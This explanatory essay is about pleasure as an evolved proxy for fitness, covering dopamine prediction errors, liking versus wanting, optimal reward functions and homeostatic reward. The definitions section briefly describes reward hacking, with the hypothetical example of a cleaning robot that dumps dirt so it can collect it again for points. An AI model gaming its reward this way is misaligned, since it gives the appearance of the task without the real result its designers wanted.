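# Pleasure as an evolved proxy for survival, and how it misfires

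## What pleasure, reward and fitness mean

Pleasure is the good side of feeling, and includes enjoyment, liking and gladness. It steers behaviour, because animals go back to what pleased them. The usual explanation is natural selection. Animals that enjoyed eating, resting and mating left more offspring than animals that did not, and the offspring inherited the enjoyment. But animals enjoy the taste of food, which does not always match how nourishing it is. Psychologists and philosophers have written about that mismatch since the nineteenth century, and people who train artificial agents with rewards now argue over whether their systems have a similar one.

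Sweetness is a simple case. For most of human ancestry, sweet things such as fruit and honey were also good sources of calories. Our ancestors could not sense calories before swallowing, but they could taste sugar, and liking that taste got them fed. Saccharin tastes sweet but supplies no energy, so sweetness can occur without calories. *The Two Facets of Pleasure* (Sizer, 2013) lists "our now dangerous love of fat, sweet, and salt" among the oddities that the evolved machinery of pleasure explains.

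*Fitness* is an organism's expected success in passing on its genes. Survival is only part of it, since an animal can live long and leave no descendants. A *proxy* is something measurable that an agent pursues because it has usually accompanied something else that matters. Sweetness is a proxy for calories, which are a proxy for fitness. A *reward function* is the rule that sets how much reward each situation yields, and animals largely inherit theirs. *Value* is the total future reward an agent has learned to expect from a situation, with later reward counting for less. Honey is rewarding at the first taste, but a hollow tree full of bees has value only for an animal that has learned there is honey inside.

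The reward function is also distinct from the *reward signal*, which is the reward an agent registers at a given moment, whatever caused it. Honey and saccharin can produce much the same signal, and so might a wire in the right part of the brain. *Wireheading* means producing the signal directly instead of bringing about what it is meant to indicate. *Evolutionary lag* is the gap between an inherited trait and the trait that would now be best, while selection is still catching up. A likely example is a sweet tooth that suited scarce fruit but persists where sugar is plentiful. *Reward hacking*, a term from machine learning, means scoring well on a reward function in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points for each load of dirt it collects might dump the dirt and collect it again.

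Pleasure is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) distinguishes a sensation from the reaction to it. For example, a taste can stay just as strong while a person stops enjoying it, and how pleasant it is varies with how well fed the person is. Philosophers still disagree about whether pleasure is a feeling or an attitude. Psychologists often avoid the question by treating pleasure as roughly the same as reward, which they can study through behaviour such as approach and acceptance. That works well enough for rats, but a computer program's reward signal is a number, and calling it a reward doesn't imply that the program enjoys it.

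### Why pleasures mostly go with benefits

Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher of evolution, thought that pleasure had to match benefit. He defined a pleasure as a feeling that a creature tries to get and keep, and a pain as a feeling that it tries to get rid of. A species that tried to keep the feelings that come with injury would soon die out, so the surviving species are those whose pleasures went, on average, with acts that kept them alive.

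Charles Darwin came to a similar view in his autobiography, while discussing whether the world holds more happiness than misery. He reasoned that either pain or pleasure can push an animal toward useful acts, but prolonged pain depresses the animal and "lessens the power of action", so pain works best as a guard against sudden dangers. Pleasure can continue without that effect. He therefore thought natural selection had made pleasurable sensations the "habitual guides" of most or all sentient beings, and he gave daily meals, exertion and company as examples. He still expected some suffering, because selection is "not perfect in its action" and tends only to make each species as successful as it can be against the others. Darwin wrote of acts beneficial "to the species", where a biologist today would usually speak of the individual and its genes.

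William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), used the same match to argue that feelings affect behaviour. His opponents held that consciousness is a by-product of the brain and, in T. H. Huxley's comparison, has no more influence on it than a steam whistle has on a locomotive. James replied that natural selection explains why suffocation is unpleasant, since an animal that liked it enough to put its head under water would die within minutes. This explanation works only if pleasure and pain affect what the animal does. Otherwise, burning could just as well feel pleasant and breathing painful.

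An opponent can reply that a fixed law ties each feeling to a brain process, so selection acts on the brain processes and the feelings come along with them. James thought his scientific opponents would be embarrassed to rely on so convenient a harmony. His objection has some force, but it doesn't refute the reply. The biological account requires only that some brain process accompany pleasure and steer the animal, so it doesn't depend on settling this dispute.

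James also admitted that the match between pleasure and benefit has many exceptions. Drunkenness, for example, harms people, yet many of them love it. He thought such cases were confined to experiences that are "either not vital or not universal", and he cited the physiologist Fick's remark that if the rivers ran with alcohol, people would by now either hate it or have nerves that could tolerate it. Selection can correct a harmful liking only when enough animals meet the harm for long enough, so it doesn't correct a liking for something rare or new.

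### How an animal learns what to expect

An animal that inherits a liking for sugar still has to learn where to find it. The most influential account of how it does so comes from *reinforcement learning*, which is learning by trial and error from a reward signal, in animals or machines. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the idea from Edward Thorndike's cats, which learned to solve puzzles by trial and error, to temporal-difference learning, an algorithm that the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s.

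The algorithm runs on the *prediction error*, the gap between the reward an agent expected and what it got:

prediction error = reward + discount × value of next state − value of current state

or, in symbols, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). A state is the situation the agent is in at a given moment. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. After each step the agent corrects the value of the state it has just left by some fraction of the error, and that fraction is the learning rate. Schultz (2011), in *Potential Vulnerabilities of Neuronal Reward, Risk, and Decision Mechanisms to Addictive Drugs*, gives a simpler version in which the error is just the reward received minus the reward predicted. The term for the next state is what lets the rule run from moment to moment. With it, a move into a promising situation already counts as good news, before any reward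 has arrived.

Suppose a light comes on and a monkey then gets a squirt of juice worth 10. The discount is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.5. The light comes on at long and unpredictable intervals, so we can treat the wait before it as worth zero throughout. Nothing follows the juice, so the state after it is also worth zero.

| Trial | Value of the light at the start | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice arrives | Value of the light afterwards |
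|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 0.9 × 7.5 − 0 = 6.75 | 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 | 7.5 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 8.75 |

After a dozen trials, the light's value is nearly 10. The juice now produces almost no error, and the light produces an error of about 9. If the experimenter then withholds the juice, the error at that moment is 0 − 10 = −10, and the light's value starts to fall. If instead a tone sounds just before the light, the tone also gains value and settles at about 9. Value spreads backward in this way from a reward to whatever reliably comes before it.

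The learning rule has no term for calories or offspring. It makes an agent better at predicting its reward signal, so if someone replaces sugar with something that produces the same signal, the agent's learned values don't change.

### Dopamine and the prediction error

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to influence others. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that many dopamine neurons in the midbrain of macaque monkeys fire in a pattern that closely resembles the error columns of the table. Dudhabhate and Costa put the share at 55 to 80 percent of the neurons recorded. These neurons fired more when a reward came unexpectedly, or when a cue that predicted reward appeared. Their firing didn't change when a fully expected reward came, and they fired less when an expected reward failed to come.

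Such a resemblance could be a coincidence, so researchers later ran sharper tests. Several of these use an effect called blocking. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) describes a version with monkeys. The animals first learned that cue A meant juice. Then A appeared together with a new cue, X, followed by the same juice, while two other new cues, B and Y, also appeared together before juice. Although X and Y had been paired with juice in the same way, the monkeys responded more to Y than to X. The rule predicts this, because A already signaled the juice and so left no error from which to learn about X. The dopamine neurons also responded strongly to Y but not to X.

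Other researchers changed the signal itself. Steinberg and colleagues made rats' dopamine neurons respond to light, then used light to switch them on during the reward at the stage when blocking should occur. The rats learned about the cue they would otherwise have ignored. In a companion experiment, which Nasser and colleagues also describe, researchers briefly silenced the neurons while rats received the food they expected. The rats then responded less to the cues, as though the food had been worse than expected. These experiments are much stronger evidence than the recordings because they show that the dopamine signal can cause learning as well as accompany it.

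Researchers still disagree about exactly what the dopamine signal encodes. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) proposed a rival to temporal-difference learning, in which a reward prompts the animal to learn what came before it. *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025) defended temporal-difference learning with an experiment on mice. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replied that the experiment had not allowed for mice generalising from one cue to another. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) found that mice with ten times as long between rewards needed about a tenth as many trials to learn (8.8 against 94), which the standard temporal-difference rule does not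 predict. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine signals of prediction errors about cues that carried no reward. The outcome matters less for machines than for neuroscience, because an engineer can program the learning rule directly.

### Liking and wanting

Dopamine does not seem to cause pleasure, though people often call it the pleasure chemical. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, was "absolutely convinced that dopamine was pleasure" when he began his career, but he changed his mind because of his own experiments. Hear This Idea's *Kent Berridge on Dopamine, Addiction, and Neuroscience* (2020), the write-up of an interview with him, gives the main finding that rats deprived of dopamine still appear to enjoy sweet food, judging by their facial expressions.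 Raising dopamine does not seem to increase their enjoyment either. Facial expressions are indirect evidence, but people with raised dopamine also do not rate their pleasures any higher.

Berridge concluded that the brain has two systems where most people had assumed one. *Liking* is the pleasure of having something, and it seems to depend on small "hotspots" scattered through the brain. *Wanting* is the pull to get it, and it involves dopamine. Sizer cites timing as further evidence. Activity in the dopamine pathways rises while an animal is pursuing its goal and drops just before the animal reaches it. A different system, which depends on the brain's opioids, then takes over.

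Wanting and liking usually go together, so separating them takes an unusual experiment. Berridge's team made neurons in part of the rats' amygdala, a region better known for its role in fear, respond to laser light. They then offered two levers that both delivered sugar, and fired the laser whenever a rat nibbled one of them. The rats fixed on that lever and ignored the other, even when using both would have got them more sugar. The laser did not seem to be pleasant in itself, because the rats took no interest in a lever that produced the laser alone. There was also no significant sign in their facial expressions that it made the sugar taste better.

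The team also tried the laser with a metal rod that gave a painful electric shock. Without the laser, rats touched the rod once or twice and then left it alone. With the laser, they kept going back to it, but showed no sign of liking the shocks any more than before. A dummy rod that gave no shock did not attract them, with or without the laser. The rats appear to have wanted the electrified rod without liking it.

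Wanting can also change faster than the simple learning rule allows. In another experiment that Hear This Idea describes, rats learned that one lever went with sugar water and another with water three times as salty as the sea, and they avoided the salty one. The experimenters then put the rats into a state that mimics a severe lack of sodium. Under the learning rule, the salt lever should have kept its bad value until the rats had tried the salt again and found it good, but they went straight for it. So an animal's wants depend on its present bodily state as well as its past rewards, and the error rule alone cannot fully explain motivation.

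### Two standards for calling a pleasure a failure

When people say that a pleasure has misfired, they may be judging it by whether it helps genes replicate or by whether it serves the agent's own goals, and these standards can lead to different judgments.

Contraception is the clearest case. Sex presumably became pleasant because it led to offspring. When a couple use contraception, the pleasure no longer helps copy their genes, but it still serves the couple well because they wanted each other and not a baby. Saccharin is a smaller example. Someone trying to lose weight buys it for their tea because it tastes sweet without adding calories.

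Severe addiction usually fails by both standards. It damages health and can crowd out work and the care of children, which lowers fitness, and it often defeats the plans of the addicted person, who may have tried many times to stop. It may also no longer be pleasant, since on Berridge's theory wanting can grow even if liking does not.

An addicted person can want a drug without the drug serving their goals, because "want" has two senses. Berridge distinguishes wanting, a pull that a cue can trigger, from the desires that people reason about and plan around. Only the latter count here as the agent's own goals. The line is blurry in practice, especially for someone who has no settled wish to quit, which is one reason to say that addiction "usually" fails the second standard rather than always.

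A pleasure that promotes fitness can also be bad for the person who feels it. The satisfaction of revenge may have helped some ancestors keep mates and territory, but it can still ruin the life of someone who would much rather not feel it.

The first standard describes what happens, though it is easy to mistake for a command. James complained that people who talk in Darwin's terms treat survival as "an absolute end" by which an animal's reactions should be judged. Physically, he argued, we can say only that if the organs behave in a certain way, survival will in fact follow. The organs themselves have no goals. Goals exist only when a creature has them, and many have nothing to do with staying alive. On that view, a couple using contraception disobey no one, because natural selection has no goals. A man who drinks away the money he was saving for his daughter, however, fails at a goal of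 his own and lets her down too.

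## How natural selection builds a reward that differs from fitness

Contraception leaves the pleasure of sex intact because that pleasure doesn't depend on having a child. Animals want food, water and sex for their own sake, not just as ways to produce descendants. One reason is that an animal that wanted only descendants could hardly learn anything.

### Why offspring cannot be the reward

Value spreads backward from a reward only one step at a time, so births come far too late for an animal to learn from them this way. A human birth follows conception by about nine months, and thousands of things happen in between. The essayist Gwern, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, compares the problem to running a business in which the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. The owner makes millions of decisions about hiring, rent and advertising, and gets one bit of information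 about all of them. If the business fails, the owner can't tell whether the cause was the accountant, the location or some event abroad.

Births are also rare. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, put the chance of a successful birth from a random sexual encounter at about 2 percent, so a person who learned only from births would count 49 encounters in 50 as failures. The problem is worse with food. Suppose a berry raises the number of young an animal rears by 5 percent. An animal that rears ten young in its life could not notice the difference, but one that likes feeling full can compare two kinds of berry in an afternoon. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, argued that utilities, the economists' term for how strongly an agent prefers each outcome, let individuals adapt quickly to unfamiliar conditions.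 By Samuelson and Swinkels' account of his argument, utilities attached only to descendants would give such individuals too small a sample to learn from.

An animal cannot observe its own fitness. Fitness is an expectation, and part of it concerns grandchildren who may be born after the animal dies. Even the things that raise fitness are often hidden. Rayo and Robson (2012) give the example of immune systems in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*. A child's fitness depends partly on how compatible its parents' immune systems are, which our ancestors could not know. But mates with compatible immune systems seem to smell good, so a person could choose fairly well by smell.

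Rayo and Robson argue that selection could build tastes around facts that held for thousands of generations, such as that fatty food supplies energy, but that each individual has to learn facts that change too fast for this, such as where today's food is. They also cite recent history as evidence that people want more than offspring. As incomes rose, people had fewer children, even though they could have afforded more.

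### Tastes that make up for poor judgment

An animal that understood how eating leads to having descendants might avoid these problems, because it could eat for that reason without needing to enjoy its meals. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that an agent with a full understanding of the world would do strictly better if it cared only about its number of descendants. In their account, natural selection favors a taste for food or sex only because the agent misjudges what food and sex lead to.

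Their model has a single choice. An animal can accept an option, such as eating something that is risky to get, or reject it. If it accepts, it succeeds (say, by living long enough to reproduce) with probability p, and if it rejects, with probability q. It doesn't know p or q and has to rely on estimates. Success is worth 1 to it, and it also gets some utility y from the act of accepting, whatever happens next. So it accepts when

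y + estimated p − estimated q > 0.

If y is zero, the animal has no taste for the food and simply follows its estimates. The best y for fitness satisfies

E[p − q | estimated p − estimated q = −y] = 0.

When an animal's taste makes eating and not eating equally appealing, the two options should, on average, be equally good for its fitness. If eating is better in those cases, a slightly stronger taste would raise fitness.

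In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the animal sees it exactly. The true q is always 1/3, but the animal's estimate of q is pure noise, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. When its two estimates are equal, the true p averages 1/2, which is more than 1/3, so it should eat. The best taste is y = 1/3. The animal succeeds 50 percent of the time without the taste and about 52.5 percent with it. An animal that knew q would succeed 55.6 percent of the time, so the taste recovers about half of the success lost to the bad estimate.

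Better knowledge would help more, but it is much harder to evolve. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that if some animals like carrots a little more than others do, selection can favour whichever degree of liking works best, however complicated the chemistry behind it. Evolving an understanding of vitamin A and its effects on the body would take far more trial and error.

The model also implies that the strength of a taste is a poor guide to how much its object matters to fitness. The strength depends on the mistake the animal would make without the taste, counting only close cases where the taste could change its choice. Courtship matters a great deal to reproduction, but an animal that likes sex and knows how courtship leads to it needs no separate taste for courting. But the urge to blink becomes overwhelming within seconds, presumably because people almost never have a good reason to resist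 it.

The same reasoning may explain temptation. Suppose our ancestors were fairly good at judging whether a hunt was too dangerous, but bad at judging the risk of famine, since many good years can come before a terrible one. If they liked meat enough to eat whatever was in front of them, they would also go on hunts that they rightly thought foolish. An extra discomfort at leaving visible food uneaten solves the problem, because it makes them eat the meat at hand without making them hunt more. Samuelson and Swinkels think this is why people keep eating cashews from a bowl in front of them, but have little trouble ignoring the same nuts once they are out of sight in a cupboard. If they are right, abundance does not fully explain the conflict people feel about food, because some of that conflict would have been useful to their ancestors. The model shows that such a feeling could be useful,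 though not that it evolved for this reason.

### The best reward for a given learner

In the economists' model the agent makes one decision. Real animals learn over a lifetime, and Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward function would serve such a learner best. They took a learning agent A, a range of environments it might live in, and a fitness function F that gives a score to any complete life. With a reward function r, the agent learns and behaves in a certain way, which produces a life history h. The *optimal reward function* is the one that gives the highest expected fitness:

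r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)],

where the average runs over the environments and over chance events within each life. The agent never sees F. It tries to collect reward, and F only measures how its life went. The definition is always relative to a particular learner, so a slow learner and a quick one may need different rewards in the same world.

They tested the idea in a simulated six-by-six grid that barriers divide into four rooms. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, and the corners differ from one environment to the next. An agent that eats stops being hungry for one time step, and each such step adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 on every step, so a drink lasts about ten steps on average. Each agent lives for 75,000 steps. It learns by Q-learning,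 which is related to the temporal-difference rule and gives a value to each action in each situation.

The reward could depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 ways of assigning numbers between −1 and 1 to the four combinations, and this one produced the most fitness:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
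| Fed | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so its behavior depends mostly on the rewards in the top row. In that row, the reward is 0.04 lower when the agent is thirsty than when it is not. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one included some penalty for thirst, and performance was highest with a penalty of 0.04.

A penalty helps because it gives the agent immediate feedback that drinking was good. An agent rewarded only for eating gets no such feedback at the water. It has to drink, cross the grid, and eat, and the value of the meal then has to spread backward through all the squares in between. The agent would learn this given unlimited time, but its life is limited, and it could have been eating during the steps it spends learning.

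A large reward for drinking fails for a different reason. In the table, both hungry states are slightly unpleasant, so an agent that stays by the water never gets more than −0.01, and only a meal gives it positive reward. If being hungry but not thirsty were worth +0.5, the agent could stay by the water, drink whenever its thirst returned, and collect about as much on nearly every step as the table gives for a meal. It would have little reason to walk to the food. In the simulations, some reward functions did keep agents free of thirst much more of the time than the best one did, but those agents ate too seldom.

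The small penalty for hunger also seems to matter. The obvious reward function, which is positive when an agent is fed and zero otherwise, did very badly. Agents start out with values close to zero for every action, so a reward of zero gives them no reason to try something else. With a small penalty for hunger, whatever an agent tries soon looks worse than what it hasn't tried, so it keeps exploring until it finds food.

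Fitness in this simulation is just eating, which the agent can sense perfectly. So the problem goes beyond offspring being late and invisible. Even if an animal could feel its fitness rising, that feeling would not be the best reward for a learner with a limited life.

A companion simulation used the same grid, with a box in each of two corners in place of the food and water. A closed box normally contained food. When an agent opened it, the box was half-open for one step, and the agent had to eat on the next step or the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. Among 54,000 reward functions, the best gave 0.5 for being fed with both boxes open, 0.3 for being fed with one open, −0.01 for being hungry while a box was half-open, and −0.05 for any other kind of hunger. A hungry agent therefore received a smaller penalty when it opened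 a box, even an empty one, so it spent the first half of its life opening them. When food arrived it could eat at once, while an agent with a fitness-based reward still had to discover that boxes were worth opening. Here too, some reward functions went too far and led agents to keep both boxes open even more, at the expense of eating.

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, an extended account of this work by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, has a more extreme result. A simulated bird looks for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. After the bird eats it, another worm appears at the end of a different corridor, and the bird can't see it until it gets there. The bird plans its route, but badly, because it assumes that worms stay where it last found them. Over 10,000 steps, birds rewarded only for eating caught about one worm on average, because they got stuck. Birds that moved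 at random caught about 61. Birds with the best reward function, which gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing things they hadn't done recently, caught about 409. The taste for novelty made up for the bird's faulty planning, much as the taste for food made up for a bad estimate in the economists' model.

Real animals behave as if they have such tastes. Singh and colleagues describe older experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, and crossed electrified grids to do it. Monkeys pressed bars for a chance to look out of a window. Curiosity is probably an inherited reward, like sweetness, rather than a learned link between exploring and food. A learned link fades unless food keeps following, but the appetite for exploring does not. Children also begin to explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that it is useful.

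### Letting the rewards evolve

Singh and colleagues found their winners by trying every reward function on a list and averaging the results. Evolution has no such list, and no one tells it what fitness is. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, came closer to the natural process. Their simulated creatures lose energy as they live and move, and gain it by touching food. A creature with more energy is more likely to have a child and less likely to die, and old age kills the rest. Each creature gets its reward from a simple formula:

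reward = food weight × food eaten + 0.01 × movement weight × force of movement.

Each child inherited its parent's two weights, with small random changes and occasionally a large one, but nothing its parent had learned. The weights started near zero and could range from −10 to 10. Each run lasted about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations.

The researchers expected creatures to evolve a liking for food and a dislike of effort. The liking for food appeared in all five runs, and most food weights ended above 4. In three runs the creatures also evolved a slight dislike of movement, which saves energy. In the other two they evolved a strong liking for it, though this can make them too active and waste energy they need for breeding. Kanagawa and Doya guess, but did not test, that enjoying movement helps newborns, which must find food by chance before they can learn to look for it, and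 hinders creatures that already know how to forage. This would fit the results with the boxes and the worms, where rewards that looked pointless helped an agent that had not yet learned enough. Five runs are too few to show how often each outcome would occur.

The result depended on the environment. When the food patch moved, creatures in all five runs mostly came to dislike movement. When the arena was small and food was easy to find, the food weight rose only slightly and the movement weight showed no clear trend, presumably because almost any creature could survive there. In worlds with an added poor or poisonous food, the weights for the added food also tended to be unstable, while the weight for normal food stayed reliable. Selection in these simulations shaped a reward closely only where mistakes led to death, so we should expect animals to have some likings that selection has barely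 shaped.

There may also be no fixed best reward for evolution to reach. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) point out in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* that an agent's fitness depends on how other agents behave. As the others learn and evolve, the best reward for each agent changes too.

### A slow process that checks a fast one

Gwern describes two processes, one inside the other. The outer process is selection by survival and reproduction. It is slow and wasteful, but it acts on the real outcome, because a lineage persists only if it leaves descendants. The inner process is learning from reward. It can correct an animal's behavior within seconds, but it can also teach it the wrong behavior, because reward is only a proxy for fitness. Animals with a misleading reward leave fewer young, so the reward changes over generations.

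Engineers have built systems on the same plan. Gwern cites agents that DeepMind trained to play capture the flag in the video game Quake. The goal was to win matches, but one result per match is too little to learn from, so each of 30 agents learned from its own internal rewards for events during the match, such as capturing a flag. Between matches, an evolutionary procedure replaced agents that lost too often with copies of better ones whose settings, including the internal rewards, had been altered. An agent that scored many points would still be replaced if its team kept losing.

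The outer process, natural selection, is accurate only on average. A falling tree can kill a very fit animal, so one death is weak evidence about whether the animal had good tastes. Selection needs many lives to distinguish a slightly better reward from luck. It also needs offspring that resemble their parents. Gwern thinks bankruptcy has improved companies much less than death has improved animals because a successful company cannot copy itself.

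He uses the two levels to explain why pain hurts, when a neutral warning of damage would seem sufficient and kinder. Some people do have the warning without the hurt. Patients who take morphine after a pain has begun sometimes report that it is as intense as before but that they no longer mind it. So an animal that noticed its injuries without minding them seems possible.

Gwern answers by describing an attempt to build such a warning. The surgeon Paul Brand spent years developing gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure and signalled danger to people who had lost the sense of pain to leprosy or diabetes. The patients ignored the signals because stopping was a nuisance and carrying on had an immediate benefit. Brand's team then added electric shocks, but some patients switched off the device, did the dangerous thing, and switched it on again. People without pain make the ordinary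 mistake of putting an immediate benefit ahead of their long-term safety, and they keep making it until they have seriously injured themselves.

On this account, pain hurts because an animal's plans are unreliable. A mind that felt good whenever it carried out what it believed was the best plan would feel good even while running across burning sand to reach water. If the water weren't there, nothing about the run would make it stop. Pain adds a penalty that the planner can outweigh but can't remove. People accept pain to get vaccinated or, in the extreme case, to cut off a trapped hand, but they need a strong reason. If the benefit doesn't arrive, the pain continues to count against the plan.

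Pain is an evolved signal that can be wrong in both directions. Chronic pain can continue when it serves no purpose, and plenty of fatal diseases are painless at first. Gwern therefore goes too far in calling pain a "ground truth". It is better described as a check that is more reliable than the animal's plans but less reliable than death. This fits the story of the gloves, where the shocks hurt but failed because the patients could switch them off. A signal can correct a bad planner only if the planner can't easily turn it off.

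### Sweetness lost and regained

If selection builds likings around what is useful, animals whose diets change should eventually like different things. Sweet taste is a good test because biologists know the genes involved. Mammals detect sugar with a receptor made of two proteins, and the gene for one of them, *Tas1r2*, is specific to sweetness.

That gene is broken in cats, and Li, Li and colleagues (2005) traced their lack of interest in sugar to the defect in *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar*. *Cats and Carbohydrates* reports that cats cannot tell sugar water from plain water, and that their taste nerves respond to salt, sour and bitter substances but not to sugar. Lions have the same broken gene and are also indifferent to sugar. A hunter that lives on meat gains little from liking fruit, so a mutation that destroys the receptor does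 it almost no harm.

The review *A Matter of Taste* reports that several lineages of carnivores lost the gene independently, which is less likely to be an accident than a loss in a single species. *From the ultrasonic to the infrared* describes a similar pattern in bats. In a survey of 42 species, the gene was intact in all except three vampire bats, which drink blood. The match with diet isn't perfect, since ferrets and Canadian otters eat meat and still have an intact gene. A few such exceptions are not very surprising, because disuse lets a gene decay but doesn't force it to.

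Birds provide a stronger test, because some of them regained the ability to taste sugar. Birds lack *Tas1r2*, and *The avian taste system* links the loss to their descent from meat-eating dinosaurs. Yet hummingbirds live on nectar and strongly prefer sugar. Mutations have made their umami receptor, which in other animals detects the savoury taste of protein, sensitive to sugar. *Synergism, Bifunctionality, and the Evolution of a Gradual Sensory Trade-off* dates the change by reconstructing ancient receptors and testing them. The receptor of the common ancestor of all hummingbirds responded strongly to sugar, but that of the earlier ancestor they share with swifts did not. Hummingbirds therefore acquired the response at least 22 million years ago, after splitting from swifts.

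A broken gene can spread if selection doesn't act against it, but a new sugar detector is much harder to explain without selection favoring it, particularly in birds that depend on sugar. Sunbirds and sugarbirds, which also drink nectar, strongly prefer sugar. Still, these studies are more about detecting sugar than enjoying it. A cat that can't taste sugar can't enjoy the taste, and we can't tell whether its brain would still treat sweetness as good if it received the signal.

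### Whether pleasure represents fitness

In *No Pain, No Gain (in Darwinian Fitness)* (2018), the philosopher Benjamin Kozuch claims that pleasure and pain represent effects on fitness in the way that seeing red represents a colour. On this view, the awfulness of a burn represents how much events of this kind lower a person's fitness.

Kozuch argues that people seek out what felt good and avoid what felt bad, and that stronger feelings motivate them more. An animal therefore does best if its feelings match the average effect of each kind of event on fitness. One that found scratches agonising might not push through a thicket to reach food it badly needed. Selection therefore pushes feelings toward this match. He then adds a common philosophical theory that a mental state represents whatever it would vary with in good conditions, with the system working properly. Together, these claims imply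 that pleasure and pain represent average effects on fitness.

The average matters because most sex leads to no child, but a child raises fitness so much that the average is still high. The theory also covers the agony of seeing one's child injured. The child carries half of one's genes, so the injury lowers one's own fitness. Other philosophers had proposed that pain represents harm to the body, which leaves out this case because one's own body is unharmed.

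Pain doesn't always match harm. Vaccinations hurt but do good, and a migraine can be terrible without any injury. Kozuch replies that vaccinations are too recent for selection to have acted on them, and that a migraine is a false alarm, in which the brain treats an internal disturbance like a blow to the head. Murat Aydede and Matthew Fulkerson raised a different objection to theories of this kind, that someone can know what pain is without having any concept of harm or fitness, which would be odd if pain represented either one. Kozuch gives what seems a fair reply, that people can also know what red looks like without having heard of the wavelengths that surfaces reflect.

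The work on optimal rewards raises another problem for Kozuch. His argument depends on the best feelings being those that match average fitness effects, and Samuelson and Swinkels show that this is generally false. The best taste for a thing corrects the animal's mistakes in close cases, and its strength need not match the thing's value. The simulations support this. In the hungry-thirsty world, an agent that never drinks soon can't eat at all, yet the best reward for relieving thirst while hungry was only 0.04, compared with 0.5 or more for being fed. The simulated birds did best when their reward weighted novelty nearly seven times as heavily as eating, though only eating raised their fitness. These worlds were stable and the agents' rewards were close to the best available, so Kozuch can't attribute the mismatch to bad conditions.

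He could make a weaker claim, that good feelings usually go with what raises fitness and bad ones with what lowers it. That is plausible, and close to what Spencer said in the nineteenth century. But he would have to give up the idea that the strength of a feeling represents the size of the effect on fitness. A pleasure may be intense because its object affects fitness a great deal, or only because our ancestors would have neglected it otherwise.

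## How hunger and satiety keep pleasure tied to need

In the simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another, the best reward function gave a different reward for each bodily state. Real pleasures also vary with bodily state. In 1971 the physiologist Michel Cabanac and his colleagues asked people to rate a sweet solution before and after swallowing glucose syrup. People found the sweetness less pleasant after the syrup, unless they had been dieting for a long time, as Berridge recounts in *Modulation of Taste Affect by Hunger, Caloric Satiety, and Sensory-Specific Satiety* (1991).

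The pleasure of heat and cold depends on need in the same way. In *Pleasure: The Common Currency*, an essay from the early 1990s, Cabanac reports that people whose bodies are too cold enjoy moderate heat on the skin and dislike cold, while overheated people enjoy cold and dislike heat. Once their temperature returns to normal, both sensations become nearly neutral. He coined the word *alliesthesia* for this dependence of pleasure on the body's internal state.

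People who say that food tastes less good may only mean that they no longer want to eat. So Berridge repeated the test on rats. He ran sweet solutions into their mouths and filmed their faces, counting tongue movements and paw licks as signs of liking, and gapes and headshakes as signs of disgust. Rats that had just eaten their fill of cereal showed fewer signs of liking. So did rats that had received sweetened milk directly into the stomach. The milk never touched their tongues, so these rats can't simply have grown tired of a taste.

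Cabanac also thought that pleasure lets an animal compare needs that have nothing else in common. In one experiment, people in swimsuits walked on a treadmill in a climate chamber and rated the temperature and the exercise separately. The slope ranged from 0 to 24 percent and the air from 5 to 25 °C. In later sessions they could set either the slope or the temperature. They chose cold air when the slope was steep and lukewarm air when the treadmill was level. These were the combinations whose two ratings added up to the most pleasure.

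### Reward as the closing of a gap

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into a reward function. The body has a set point, which is its ideal level of energy, water, warmth and so on. *Drive*, written D, measures how far the body is from that point. The reward from a meal is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

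reward = D(H) − D(H + K)

Here H is the body's present state and K is the change the meal makes to it. Suppose there is only one need, the drive is the square of the distance from the set point, and a meal changes H by 2 units.

| State before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 below the set point | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| 2 below | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 below | 1 | 1 | 0 |
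| At the set point | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The food is the same in every row. An animal that is one unit short of its set point gains nothing by eating, because the meal takes it one unit past that point.

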